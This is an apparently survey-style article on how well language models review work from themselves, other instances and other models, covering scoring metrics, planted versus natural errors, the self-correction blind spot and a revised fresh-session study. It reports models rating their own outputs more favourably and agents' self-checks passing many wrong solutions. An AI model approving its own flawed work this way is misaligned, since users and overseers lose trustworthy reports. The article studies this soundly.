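# Testing how well language models review work from other instances and earlier passes

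## What a review evaluation measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce code, reports and mathematical proofs, and people increasingly have a language model check such work before they rely on it. The checker can be the model that did the work, a second copy of it, or a model from another company. A review evaluation measures how well a model does this checking. The experimenters have the model review work whose errors they already know, then count the errors it catches, the errors it misses and the unfounded complaints it makes.

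Papers use several terms loosely, so this section defines them. One set of trained weights can run as many copies at once. Each copy is an instance and has its own context, which is the text available to it. A session is one continuous conversation whose whole history stays in the model's context, and a pass is one complete review of a piece of work. The author model is the model that produced the work (also called the "generator" or "solver"), and the reviewer is the model or instance that checks it (also called the "verifier" or "critic").

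Suppose someone asks a model for a function that returns the mean of the last n sensor readings, or the mean of all readings if there are fewer than n. The model writes this:

```python
def recent_mean(values, n):
    return sum(values[-n:]) / n
```

Given the readings 4 and 8, with n = 5, the function returns 12/5 = 2.4, but the right answer is 6. The code divides by n even when it has added up fewer than n numbers.

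In self-review, the user asks for a check in the same conversation, so the reviewer sees the request, the code and the discussion that led to it. In a fresh-session review, the user pastes the code into a new session with the same model. In a cross-model review, the user pastes it into a different model. After any of these, the user can ask for a second pass. Each review may catch or miss the division bug, and may also flag something harmless.

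### Listing errors and judging answers

In some experiments, the reviewer lists the errors it finds. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 (Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each containing five deliberate errors. In other experiments, the reviewer gives only a verdict. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) gave models a problem and a proposed answer, and had them reason before judging the answer "correct" or "incorrect".

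"False positive" means opposite things in these two papers. Song uses it for a finding that matches no known error, so the reviewer was too strict. Lu and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive verdict, so their false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer accepts, and the reviewer was too lenient. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) also tests verdicts, with twelve models judging modules written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, but it treats "buggy" as the positive class. The terms "false alarm" and "wrong acceptance" avoid this confusion. A false alarm is a finding that matches no real error, or the rejection of correct work. A wrong acceptance is a verdict of "correct" on work that is wrong.

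An evaluation has to report both how often a reviewer accepts buggy code and how often it rejects correct code, because a script that labeled everything buggy would never accept buggy code. Mahmud used 114 pairs of modules, one correct and one buggy, and showed the reviewer one module at a time. Eleven of the twelve models wrongly accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted only 1.8% of the buggy modules and rejected 58.8% of the correct ones.

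A verdict without an explanation can also be right by luck. Mahmud had two models audit the explanation behind every correct "buggy" verdict. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked each explanation the models had labelled spurious. Overall, 94% of the explanations named the real defect. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, calling 74% of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explaining only 41%. An experiment that asks for a list of errors is less exposed to lucky guesses, because each finding has to match a known error.

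### Recall, precision and F1

Recall is the share of known errors that the review finds. Precision is the share of the review's findings that match known errors. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low.

In Song's fresh-session reviews, for example, a review returned 4.5 findings on average, of which 1.4 matched one of the five deliberate errors and 3.1 matched none. Recall is therefore 1.4/5 = 28%, precision is 1.4/4.5 = 31%, and F1 is about 29%. The published values, 27.1%, 31.5% and 28.6%, differ slightly because of rounding and because Song computes each measure per session and then averages. For the same reason, the published F1 is not the harmonic mean of the published precision and recall.

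Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *CodeReviewBench* that a reviewer can score well on precision alone by saying almost nothing, or on recall alone by flagging everything. Their benchmark compares commercial tools that comment on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base. Among 15 tools, CodeRabbit ranked first in recall and fourteenth in precision, while Graphite ranked fourteenth in recall and second in precision. The benchmark therefore lets users weight precision (P) and recall (R) using F_β = (1 + β²)PR/(β²P + R), where a β above 1 favours recall and a β below 1 favours precision. The choice of β changes the ranking of the tools, so using F1 already involves a judgement about how serious a missed bug is compared with a wasted minute of reading.

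When the reviewer gives verdicts, precision is usually the share of accepted answers that are correct. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, and a reviewer accepts 54 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones, it has raised false alarms on 6 of 60 correct answers and wrongly accepted 10 of 40 wrong ones. Its precision is 54/64, or 84%, compared with 60% without any review. Lu and colleagues call this 24-point difference the verifier gain.

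### Planted and natural errors

All of these measures need a list of known errors. One way to get one is to plant the errors, so that the experimenter knows exactly what and where each one is. In Song's study, each piece of work received five planted errors, for a total of 150: a factual error, an internal contradiction, a failure to handle the real operating context, a recoverability gap and a missing function. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 planted them in dedicated sessions, so the same model wrote the work, added the errors and then served as the same-model reviewer. Nobody has checked whether this made the errors easier or harder for it to find.

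Planted errors may differ from errors that occur unprompted. Mahmud tested this on 42 circuit designs for which both kinds existed. The real bugs came from code-generating models that had failed on the task, and the planted ones from changing a single operator in correct code. Twelve reviewer models together missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in 9 of 504. Mahmud offers the plausible explanation that a swapped operator is one visibly odd token, while a model's own bug sits inside code that the model generated to look right. The false-alarm rates on the correct versions were nearly the same (22% and 21%), as expected, since the correct code was identical.

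*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of code review by five models, reports a far larger gap. F1 fell from 0.847 to 0.066 when it counted only real samples. The synthetic bugs were small (a median of five lines), followed well-known patterns and came one at a time. I would be careful with the size of that drop, because F1 includes precision, which falls whenever the list of real bugs is incomplete, however hard the bugs are to find. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), eleven people with Python experience sorted synthetic bugs from real ones and were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, which suggests that synthetic bugs can look natural. But how bugs look to people doesn't settle whether a model finds the two kinds equally easy to catch, which is what Mahmud measured.

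Natural errors are mistakes that the author made unprompted and someone later confirmed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected theirs from the histories of software projects. They used bugs that a human reviewer pointed out and the developer then fixed, and bugs that were discovered after the change was merged. They did not use raw human comments as the reference because these include nitpicks and miss valid points. They inspected 40 of these bugs by hand and found that 37 were concrete defects that a reviewer could have detected from the available context.

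Nobody has a complete list of the natural errors in a piece of work. Zhang and colleagues examined a reference set of 136 issues that experts had compiled for 50 pull requests. At least three independent families of tools had raised each of 41 concerns missing from the set. Manual inspection of the most common ones confirmed that many were genuine bugs, including an off-by-one error that ten tools had flagged and a web page that inserted raw HTML without sanitising it. Others were real but minor. Zhang and colleagues say that agreement between tools is only suggestive, because tools with similar training may share the same mistaken complaints. Some issues in the set were also questionable. No tool found six of the 136, and four of those six were style concerns that experienced reviewers would normally skip. At least three other issues in the set were wrong or debatable. New attempts to curate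 the same 50 pull requests kept finding real issues that the previous attempt had missed.

If the list of known errors is incomplete, some correct findings are counted as false alarms. This can happen even when the experimenter planted the errors. For example, the function above also crashes when n is 0. If the experimenter has recorded only the division bug, a reviewer that correctly reports the crash gets a lower precision score. Song says this happens in his scoring.

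Researchers have dealt with incomplete reference lists in different ways. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, attach one known defect to each pull request and count other sound comments separately, as valid suggestions. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) omits precision because a comment outside the reference list may still be valid. Yang and colleagues report recall within the first k findings, which at least limits how much a reviewer can gain by flagging everything, and describe their results only as recovery of known bugs. Adding errors found by models to the list doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Yang and colleagues note, the list still omits bugs that the models overlook.

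Labels can also be wrong. Mahmud found six modules labeled buggy that behaved exactly like the correct version and had failed their tests because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of all the missed bugs before Mahmud removed them.

### Matching findings to errors

Scoring a review requires deciding whether the reviewer's comment describes the same error the experimenter recorded. For example, a reviewer may write "this breaks on short lists" when the experimenter recorded "divides by n instead of the number of readings summed".

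Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gives a rule for matching findings to known errors without a model. A finding gets 3 points if it cites the same line as the known error, or 1 point if it cites a line within five of it. It gets up to 4 points for the share of the error's keywords that appear in its description, and 1 point for naming the right error type. A total of 2.0 or more counts as a match, so citing the right line is enough, whatever the finding says about it. In the two-line function above, the complaint about n = 0 would count as finding the division bug because it cites the same line, even though it never mentions that bug. The keywords were in Korean, like the work under review, but 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run came back in English, so the rule may have scored those reviews too low. Song did not check the matches by hand.

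Most recent benchmarks use a language model as judge instead. Yang and colleagues take the majority vote of three judge models from different companies. On 40 reviews that the researchers labelled themselves, the panel agreed with their labels at κ = 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) adds one-to-one matching between comments and errors, so that one vague comment cannot be credited with finding several errors. Its judge reached κ = 0.75 in validation, and a check with a second judge gave 0.616.

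Judges differ in strictness. Pereira and colleagues had three judges score the same comments from nine review systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave every system its highest usefulness score and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave every system its lowest, although the judges agreed on the direction of the differences between systems. In a separate check on 60 reviews, the judge Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority of three expert developers 71.7% of the time. The experts did not agree well with each other either, with pairwise agreement between 0.48 and 0.75. Agreement was lower here than in Yang and colleagues' panel, perhaps because whether a comment is worth having is a looser question than whether it names a particular bug. A comparison between two reviewers under the same judge therefore deserves more trust than either one's absolute score, and recall figures from different benchmarks are hardly comparable.

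### What two reviews find together

Suppose each of two reviews finds 40 of 100 known errors. Their union recall, the share of errors that at least one of them finds, depends on how far their hits coincide. Write r1 and r2 for the two recalls and ρ for the correlation between their hits across the errors, counting a hit as 1 and a miss as 0. Then

P(both) = r1·r2 + ρ·√(r1(1−r1)·r2(1−r2))

union = r1 + r2 − P(both)

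When both recalls are 0.4, the square root is 0.24. If the hits are independent, ρ is 0, and the two reviews share 16 errors and find 64 in total. At ρ = 0.5, they share 16 + 12 = 28 and find 52 in total. If they always find the same errors, ρ is 1, and the second review adds none to the 40 found by the first.

Two reviews run in isolation can still have correlated hits, because some errors are easier to catch than others. Say 50 of the 100 errors are conspicuous and each review catches each of them with probability 0.7, while the other 50 are obscure and each review catches each of them with probability 0.1. Each review still finds 40 on average. The two reviews share 50 × 0.49 + 50 × 0.01 = 25, so the union is 55 and ρ is about 0.38, even though they have no common blind spot beyond the difficulty of the errors. A union below the independence figure is therefore to be expected, and Song's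 measured unions fell below it. A negative correlation is possible in principle. If the second review looked only where the first had found nothing and still caught 40 errors, the union would be 80.

False alarms also accumulate, so it matters how an ensemble (several independent reviews merged into one list) combines its findings. In a made-up example, three reviews check work that contains 100 real errors and 200 harmless passages. Each review catches each error with probability 0.4 and flags each harmless passage with probability 0.1, all independently.

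| Findings kept | Real errors | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review alone | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Union: any of three | 78 | 54 | 59% |
| Vote: at least two of three | 35 | 6 | 86% |
| Unanimity: all three | 6 | fewer than 1 | 97% |

The union nearly doubles the number of errors found but produces a list of 132 items to read. Majority voting removes most of the false alarms, but it finds fewer real errors than a single review does, because each reviewer catches a given error less than half the time and so most real errors fail to win a majority. Requiring all reviewers to agree discards nearly every item.

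A table that showed only precision would make requiring reviewers to be unanimous look best. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) makes the general objection that a pipeline can raise its precision by deleting doubtful findings, and precision doesn't show how many of the deleted findings were real errors.

All of this assumes that the reviews differ. If they were identical, every row of the table would show 40 and 20. Mahmud sampled five verdicts per module from each of three models, with some randomness, and took the majority. All five verdicts agreed on 93–94% of the items, and taking the majority changed accuracy by between −1.3 and 0 points. Requiring unanimity to accept an answer means taking the union of the rejections, since one rejection is enough to reject it. This lowers wrong acceptances and raises false alarms.

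### Ways of separating the reviewer from the author

People use a separate reviewer in the hope that the errors it finds will overlap less with those the author would have noticed anyway. Song's cross-model study describes five ways to reduce that overlap. The experimenter can hide the conversation that produced the work, hide earlier reviews of it, or show the reviewer only the result, without the original request. The reviewer can also be a different model, or have a role in which it doesn't answer to the author and so has less reason to defer.

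Showing the reviewer the original request can help it find some faults but may make it miss others. A reviewer that sees only `recent_mean` can't know that dividing by n is wrong, because someone might have wanted missing readings to count as zero. Song hypothesizes, though this is untested, that a reviewer that also sees the request checks the work against the stated requirements and overlooks faults they don't cover.

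Song's conditions combine these separations as follows.

| Review | Session | Sees an earlier review | Sees the request | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | writing session | no | yes, in the history | author's |
| Repeated self-review | writing session | yes | yes, in the history | author's |
| Sub-agent review | new | no | yes | author's |
| Fresh session, work only | new | no | no | author's |
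| Cross-model, with request | new | no | yes | another |
| Cross-model, work only | new | no | no | another |

Few pairs of rows differ in only one column. Going from self-review to a fresh session with only the work removes both the conversation and the request, so either change could explain a difference in results. The two work-only rows give the best comparison for the effect of the model, but they also differ in ways the table doesn't show. The reviewers ran in different software with different built-in instructions, and a different model may simply be a better one. GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer in Song's study, is from a later generation than the two Google Gemini models Song also used.

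Condition names need the same care. In Lu and colleagues' "self-verification", a model receives a problem and its own answer in a new prompt. This is a fresh-session review with the request visible, and it is closer to Song's sub-agent condition than to his self-review.

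## The same error shown as the model's own and as someone else's

Early experiments tested whether language models could correct their own work by reviewing it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no outside hint about whether the first answer was right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from 95.5% correct to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, possibly because the wrong options look relevant and a request to reconsider pushes the model towards one of them. Earlier papers had reported gains, but their experimenters used the answer key to stop the process once the model was right, so it could not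 change a correct answer to a wrong one. For the stronger models, the safest reading is that rechecking didn't help. GPT-4-Turbo's GSM8K score was 3.5 points below its initial level after one round and 1.5 points below after two, a difference of seven and three answers out of 200.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the literature up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves in general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running the code, and after large-scale training in self-correction. The bottleneck was producing the feedback, because models had trouble finding what was wrong. Both papers predate reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length in writing before answering, and which often revise earlier steps.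 In slides for a conference talk later in 2024, Kamoi and colleagues already counted OpenAI's o1 among the first products that could correct themselves.

### One error in two places

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have that knowledge and fail to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tries to separate these cases by showing a model the same error in two places. In one example, the question is "What is 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer is "The answer is 3." In the external condition, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies. In the internal condition, the user's message contains only the question. Tsui writes the wrong answer into the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. In this example, the model corrects the error in the user's message but adds nothing more when the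 error is in its own reply.

The benchmark has three datasets. The first, SCLI5, contains 286 trivial questions with answers that are off by one or the wrong way round. GSM8K-SC contains 1,313 word problems in which GPT-4.1 planted one mistake in a worked solution. PRM800K-SC contains 448 harder mathematics problems with faulty solutions that language models had really produced, though not the models under test. Tsui scores each model by whether it reaches the right final answer, and defines the blind spot as

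blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's reply) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means that the model recovers equally well from errors in the user's message and in its own output, and a blind spot of 1 means that it recovers only from those in the user's message. Tsui also sets the value to 0 if the model never recovers from errors in the user's message.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that either had no reasoning training or had their reasoning mode switched off. The table shows the accuracies behind that figure, averaged over the 14 models, and the blind spot calculated from each pair. The last column shows results for an intervention described below.

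| Dataset | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Blind spot | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 45% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 68% | 50.4% |

The three blind spots in the table average 64%. This differs slightly from 64.5%, presumably because the average of many ratios isn't the ratio of two averages.

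Models vary widely around the average. On SCLI5, Meta's Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B from 0.4%. Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can also be large for a model that corrects few errors wherever they appear. Llama 3.1 8B has a blind spot of 89% on PRM800K-SC, but it reached the right answer only 18.1% of the time when the error was in the user's message, against 2.0% when it was in its own reply. Most closed models don't let outsiders write the start of a reply, so Tsui could test only two closed models, both from Anthropic. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models may differ.

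### Correction markers

Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hmm". Models used 179.5% more of these markers on GSM8K-SC when the error was in the user's message than when it was in their own reply, and 73.6% more on PRM800K-SC. Tsui traces the difference to training data, since models trained mostly on polished answers get little practice at correcting themselves. In five common datasets of example conversations, the median conversation contains no markers. In two large datasets generated by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170.

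Tsui tested this idea by adding the marker "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, which shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" helped less. On GSM8K-SC, accuracy rose to 61.1% with "But" and 60.2% with "However", compared with 79.6% with "Wait". So these models could have fixed many of the errors they left uncorrected.

But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so it is always right to prompt the model with "Wait". Tsui's experiment therefore can't show how often it would lead a model to abandon a correct answer, which is the kind of damage Huang and colleagues observed. Anyone using "Wait" as a lightweight form of review would also need to know that rate.

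Training on corrections also narrows the gap. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces and reports that its blind spot fell by 76.0%. Part of that fall occurred because the blind spot is measured relative to accuracy on errors in the user's message, which dropped in two of the three datasets. On GSM8K-SC, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% for errors in the model's own reply and fell from 65.2% to 55.6% for errors in the user's message. The blind spot fell from 97% to 35%, and it would still have fallen to 44% if accuracy on errors in the user's message had stayed at 65.2%.

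Reasoning models mostly have a small blind spot. For some it is negative, meaning they recover slightly more often from errors in their own reply than from the same errors shown as someone else's. Qwen3-14B gives the clearest comparison because it can run with reasoning on or off. Averaged over the three datasets, it recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own reply with reasoning off and 84.3% with reasoning on. With reasoning off and "Wait" added, it recovered from 86.8%. Some reasoning models still have a larger blind spot, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which had a 49% blind spot on the trivial questions.

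Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and multiply together the matrices that describe how each step of generation passes the disturbance on. The spectral radius ρ of the product, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue, determines whether the disturbance grows or dies away when the product is applied repeatedly. They claim that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ ≥ 1, and that a marker triggers correction when its relative effect on the internal state, κ, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). They report that their predictions match measured blind spots to within 3.2% (root-mean-square error).

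The threshold makes little sense when ρ is 1 or more, which is the case that matters. It is then zero or negative, so any marker with any effect should work, and the theory gives no reason for "Wait" to work better than "However". The argument also treats an error in the user's message as fixed text and an error in the model's reply as a disturbance that arose during generation, but in Tsui's experiment the experimenter inserted both as fixed text.

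### Whether authorship causes the gap

The model under test didn't write the error in either of Tsui's conditions, so the results don't show that models are more lenient toward their own work. The conditions differ in where the error appears, which changes both the text's role label (user or model) and whether the model is in the middle of a reply or starting a new one. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two changes and limits the claim to "conversational role rather than authorship".

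The error's position alone could matter a good deal. When the model's own reply ends with "The answer is 3", it looks finished, and the most likely continuation may be to stop. When the user supplies the wrong answer, the model has to write something, and a person who answers their own question seems to invite comment. The score depends only on the final answer, so the model can also earn a point by solving the problem again without noticing the error.

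Tsui's experiments on two small models give some evidence that the role label, or something close to it, affects whether a model corrects an error. He took the average difference in internal activations between errors in the user's message and errors in the model's own reply, then shifted the activations along it while the model processed an error in its own reply. On GSM8K-SC, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size left it at 1.9%. Accuracy was 65.2% when the error was in the user's message, so the shift closed a little over a third of the gap. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, which suggests that it works by a different mechanism.

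Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, came closer to testing authorship. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens (word fragments) of a solution. A separate model, Llama 3.1 405B, then altered one detail, for example by moving a decimal point or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". The first model continued from the altered text without being asked to check it. In a second version, every model continued from an altered opening that a different model had written.

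| Model | GSM8K, no alteration | Own opening, altered | Another model's opening, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

These results partly support Tsui's account, since the smaller models rarely recovered and R1 nearly always did. But the large models without reasoning training recovered on about 40% of the GSM8K problems and just over half of a set of competition problems, without an added "Wait", so "blind" is too strong for them. Some of the difference may arise because Silver and colleagues stop the solution early, which leaves the model room to reconsider, while the inserted solutions that Tsui prints as examples already end with an answer. Silver and colleagues never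 placed the error in a user's message, so their results don't show whether the models would have done better there.

For six of the seven models, accuracy on GSM8K differed by less than five points between the version where the model had written the opening and the version where another model had. QwQ did far better with its own opening, apparently because another model's style didn't trigger its usual self-checking. These results don't look like leniency towards a model's own text, although the altered detail came from outside the model in both versions.

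The 2026 paper *Self-Attribution Bias* reports that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. However, a generous rating doesn't necessarily mean that the model would miss a specific error.

### Errors the models made themselves

The inserted errors also differ from natural ones in whether the model can get the right answer. A model that can easily compute 1 + 1 is unlikely to write 3. When it makes an error unprompted, it may be unable to do better, and moving the error to the user's message won't change that.

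Tsui checked this with answers from two existing collections, using only those where the model had made an error and not corrected it. This selection makes accuracy in the internal condition zero, so the formula would give a blind spot of 100% to any model that got even one answer right in the external condition. Tsui therefore reports only the external accuracy. When the models saw their own errors in a user's message, they reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. The samples were small (76 to 274 answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters), and some of the confidence intervals extend five points either way.

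Both models corrected far fewer of their own errors than inserted ones. Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer for 89.5% of the inserted GSM8K-SC errors in the user's message, but only 6.4% of its own errors from ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 65.2% and 9.9%. ProcessBench includes olympiad problems, which are harder than GSM8K's grade-school arithmetic, but leaving out its two hardest sources raised the rates for the models' own errors only to 12.5% and 12.4%, respectively.

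Tsui reads the 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch. This reading needs a control, because a model that gets a second attempt at a question will sometimes succeed by luck, whether or not it sees the old answer. Asking the same questions again without the wrong answers would show how much of the 4.3–10.8% is due to luck.

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a larger collection of natural errors. It contains 1,236 long solutions by three reasoning models, covering mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. GPT-4 divided each solution into sections, and human annotators marked the sections that contained errors. A reviewer model had to list the faulty sections, and He and colleagues scored its list by F1.

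All three models scored lower on their own solutions than on those of other models.

| Reviewer | F1 on its own solutions | F1 on other models' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Unlike Tsui's two conditions, these columns compare different texts, and some texts are harder to check than others. But if difficulty were the only cause, the model whose solutions were easiest to check should have done better on its own work than on the others', and no model did. Chance can't be ruled out, especially for the two smaller gaps, because He and colleagues report neither confidence intervals nor the number of solutions in this comparison.

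If the gaps are real, the role label probably doesn't cause them, because DeltaBench gives the reviewer every solution as material to check. More likely, a model that misunderstands a problem while solving it misunderstands it again while reviewing. A preference for reasoning that resembles its own would have the same effect.

DeltaBench also suggests that a model that can recover from errors mid-answer may not review well. The reasoning models of the time were no better than others at listing errors. o1-preview scored 27.0% and DeepSeek-R1 28.4%, while GPT-4o mini scored 37.8% and GPT-4 Turbo, the best, 40.8%. He and colleagues also sampled solutions to see how often models' reflections on their own reasoning led to the right answer. In 67.8% of these solutions, none did, though the figure is higher than it would otherwise be because they had preselected solutions likely to contain errors.

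A fresh-session review by the same model can therefore remove the effects of role and position, but it can't supply knowledge that the author lacked.

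## Review in the writing session against review in a fresh session

When a model reviews its work in a fresh session, it no longer has the conversation that produced the work. The work also arrives in the user's message, where models correct inserted errors more readily. Song's Cross-Context Review experiment, published in March 2026 and since revised, tests whether a model finds more errors this way. Song originally reported a clear advantage over ordinary self-review, but after the revision the difference is small and not statistically significant. All of Song's papers discussed here are single-author preprints that have not been peer reviewed.

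### The argument for a fresh session

In the writing session, the model has its instructions, intermediate reasoning and design choices in context. Song argues that it anchors on them, giving early decisions too much weight and justifying the result instead of testing it. Models also tend to agree with users and to rate their own text highly, and a reviewer that doesn't know who wrote the work can't favour its author. Models use long contexts less reliably, and Song puts a typical writing session at more than 50,000 tokens, compared with about 5,000 for a fresh-session review.

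*Reasoning Shift*, a 2026 paper on how context shortens reasoning, gives some support to the point about length. The experimenters removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model continue with different amounts of text in its context. When the context included extra text or earlier turns of conversation, the models stopped reasoning sooner and used fewer words associated with self-checking and doubt. Inserting 128 tokens was enough to produce this effect. The models were solving problems, though, and reviewing finished work may be different.

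*VeriHarness* (2026) adds that a checker with the same weights as the author can focus entirely on testing particular claims. Some of the other advantages the paper lists, such as having several competing attempts at the same task to compare, don't apply to Song's reviewer.

Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, a theoretical preprint that also lacks peer review, puts the argument in terms of shared errors. If the reviewer tends to miss exactly the errors the author makes, its approval is weak evidence. Approval multiplies the odds that the work is correct by

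P(accept | correct) / P(accept | wrong)

A reviewer can't accept more than 100% of correct answers, so if it accepts 99% of wrong ones, its approval can raise the odds that an answer is correct by at most about 1%. Repeated approvals add little evidence if they all result from the same blind spot, however confident they make the reader.

Real self-checks can do much better than that extreme case. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) measured how well ten agents checked their own work on command-line tasks. On average, 90% of correct solutions and nearly 39% of wrong ones passed these checks. Passing therefore raised the odds that a solution was correct by a factor of about 2.3. Even so, only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct, because many solutions were wrong to begin with.

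Brilliant suggests that a fresh session "partially resets" the shared blind spot, but this is an assumption, so his mathematics doesn't establish that a fresh session helps. Experiments would have to test how far the assumption holds. His more general bound also assumes that, once the answer and the blind spot are fixed, the reviewer's score carries no further information about correctness. That rules out much of what a competent reviewer does, such as working through the problem again and comparing results.

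A reviewer in a fresh session may also lack requirements it needs from the discarded conversation. A fresh session therefore makes sense only if that conversation would mislead the reviewer more than inform it.

### What the reviewers saw

Song's 30 pieces of work (ten each of code, tutorials and presentation scripts) were in Korean, and each contained five planted errors, one of each type. One factual error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays as working days. Another, in a script, credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic created. Song's later paper uses the term "recoverability gap" for what appears in the review prompts as a passage that a reader could misunderstand.

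Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions, which makes 360 reviews. According to the prompts in Song's main script, the conditions were as follows:

- **Single self-review.** The model had the conversation that produced the work, including the user's request. The user then gave it the work and asked it to check facts, consistency, fitness for real use, possible misunderstandings and completeness.
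- **Second review in the same session.** The model also had its first review. The user said that something might have been missed and asked it to check again from the beginning, focusing on parts it hadn't pointed out before.
- **Sub-agent review.** The model started in a new session with the user's original request and the work, which the prompt described as an AI's output.
- **Fresh-session review.** The model started in a new session with only the work and the same review prompt as in the single self-review.

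The first and last conditions therefore differ in the visibility of the request as well as in the conversation.

The anchoring argument also applies poorly to the planted errors, because they came from separate sessions and nothing in the writing conversation had led to them. A model that defended its earlier reasoning would have no particular reason to defend an error that someone added afterwards. If the conversation still contained the original text, the reviewer could also have compared the two versions.

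### The results and the revision

The table gives F1 for each run of 30 reviews. The averages are the revised ones.

| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Single self-review | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded | 27.1% |
| Sub-agent, with request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

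The fresh session ranked first only in run 1. The single self-review beat it in run 2, and the fresh session came last of the three remaining conditions in run 3. Its score varied by 13.5 points between runs, nine times its average lead of 1.5 points over self-review. The first version of the paper claimed that the same ranking held in all three runs, but its significance tests, including the one that gave a p-value of 0.008 for the fresh session against self-review, used only run 1.

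Song found the problem with the excluded run when he audited his records for the later cross-model study. He had planned to run the reviews through Anthropic's API but lacked the credits, so he used sub-processes of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The session that launched them copied the reviews into result files, and no raw output survives. In several runs, all 30 files have the same timestamp. For the third self-review run, 92% of the finding descriptions appear word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song couldn't confirm that these were unedited model output, so he dropped the run.

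The dropped run had scored 19.4%, the lowest of the three self-review runs, so removing it raised the self-review average from about 24.6% to 27.1%. Song's revised test averages the available runs for each piece of work and compares the 30 pairs of averages. It gives p = 0.26 for the fresh session against a single self-review, so a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if the two were equally good. With the dropped run included, p would be 0.021 before any correction for multiple comparisons. The exclusion seems right to me, but the result of the main comparison therefore depends on whether 30 reviews of doubtful origin are counted.

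Song calls the remaining records "unverified rather than known to be clean", and nobody recorded the prompts that the sessions actually received. It is also unclear how the self-reviewer got the conversation from the writing session, because the first paper describes every review as running in a sub-process with no context carried over.

The fresh session's advantage over a second review in the same session remains statistically significant, with p = 0.004 in the revised test and p = 0.011 in the cross-model study, which corrects for nine comparisons. But this is weak evidence about the effect of a fresh session, because it compares a first review with a second one. The second prompt also steers the model away from what it has already reported. If the score counts only the second list of findings, a model that follows the instruction loses credit for planted errors it has already found.

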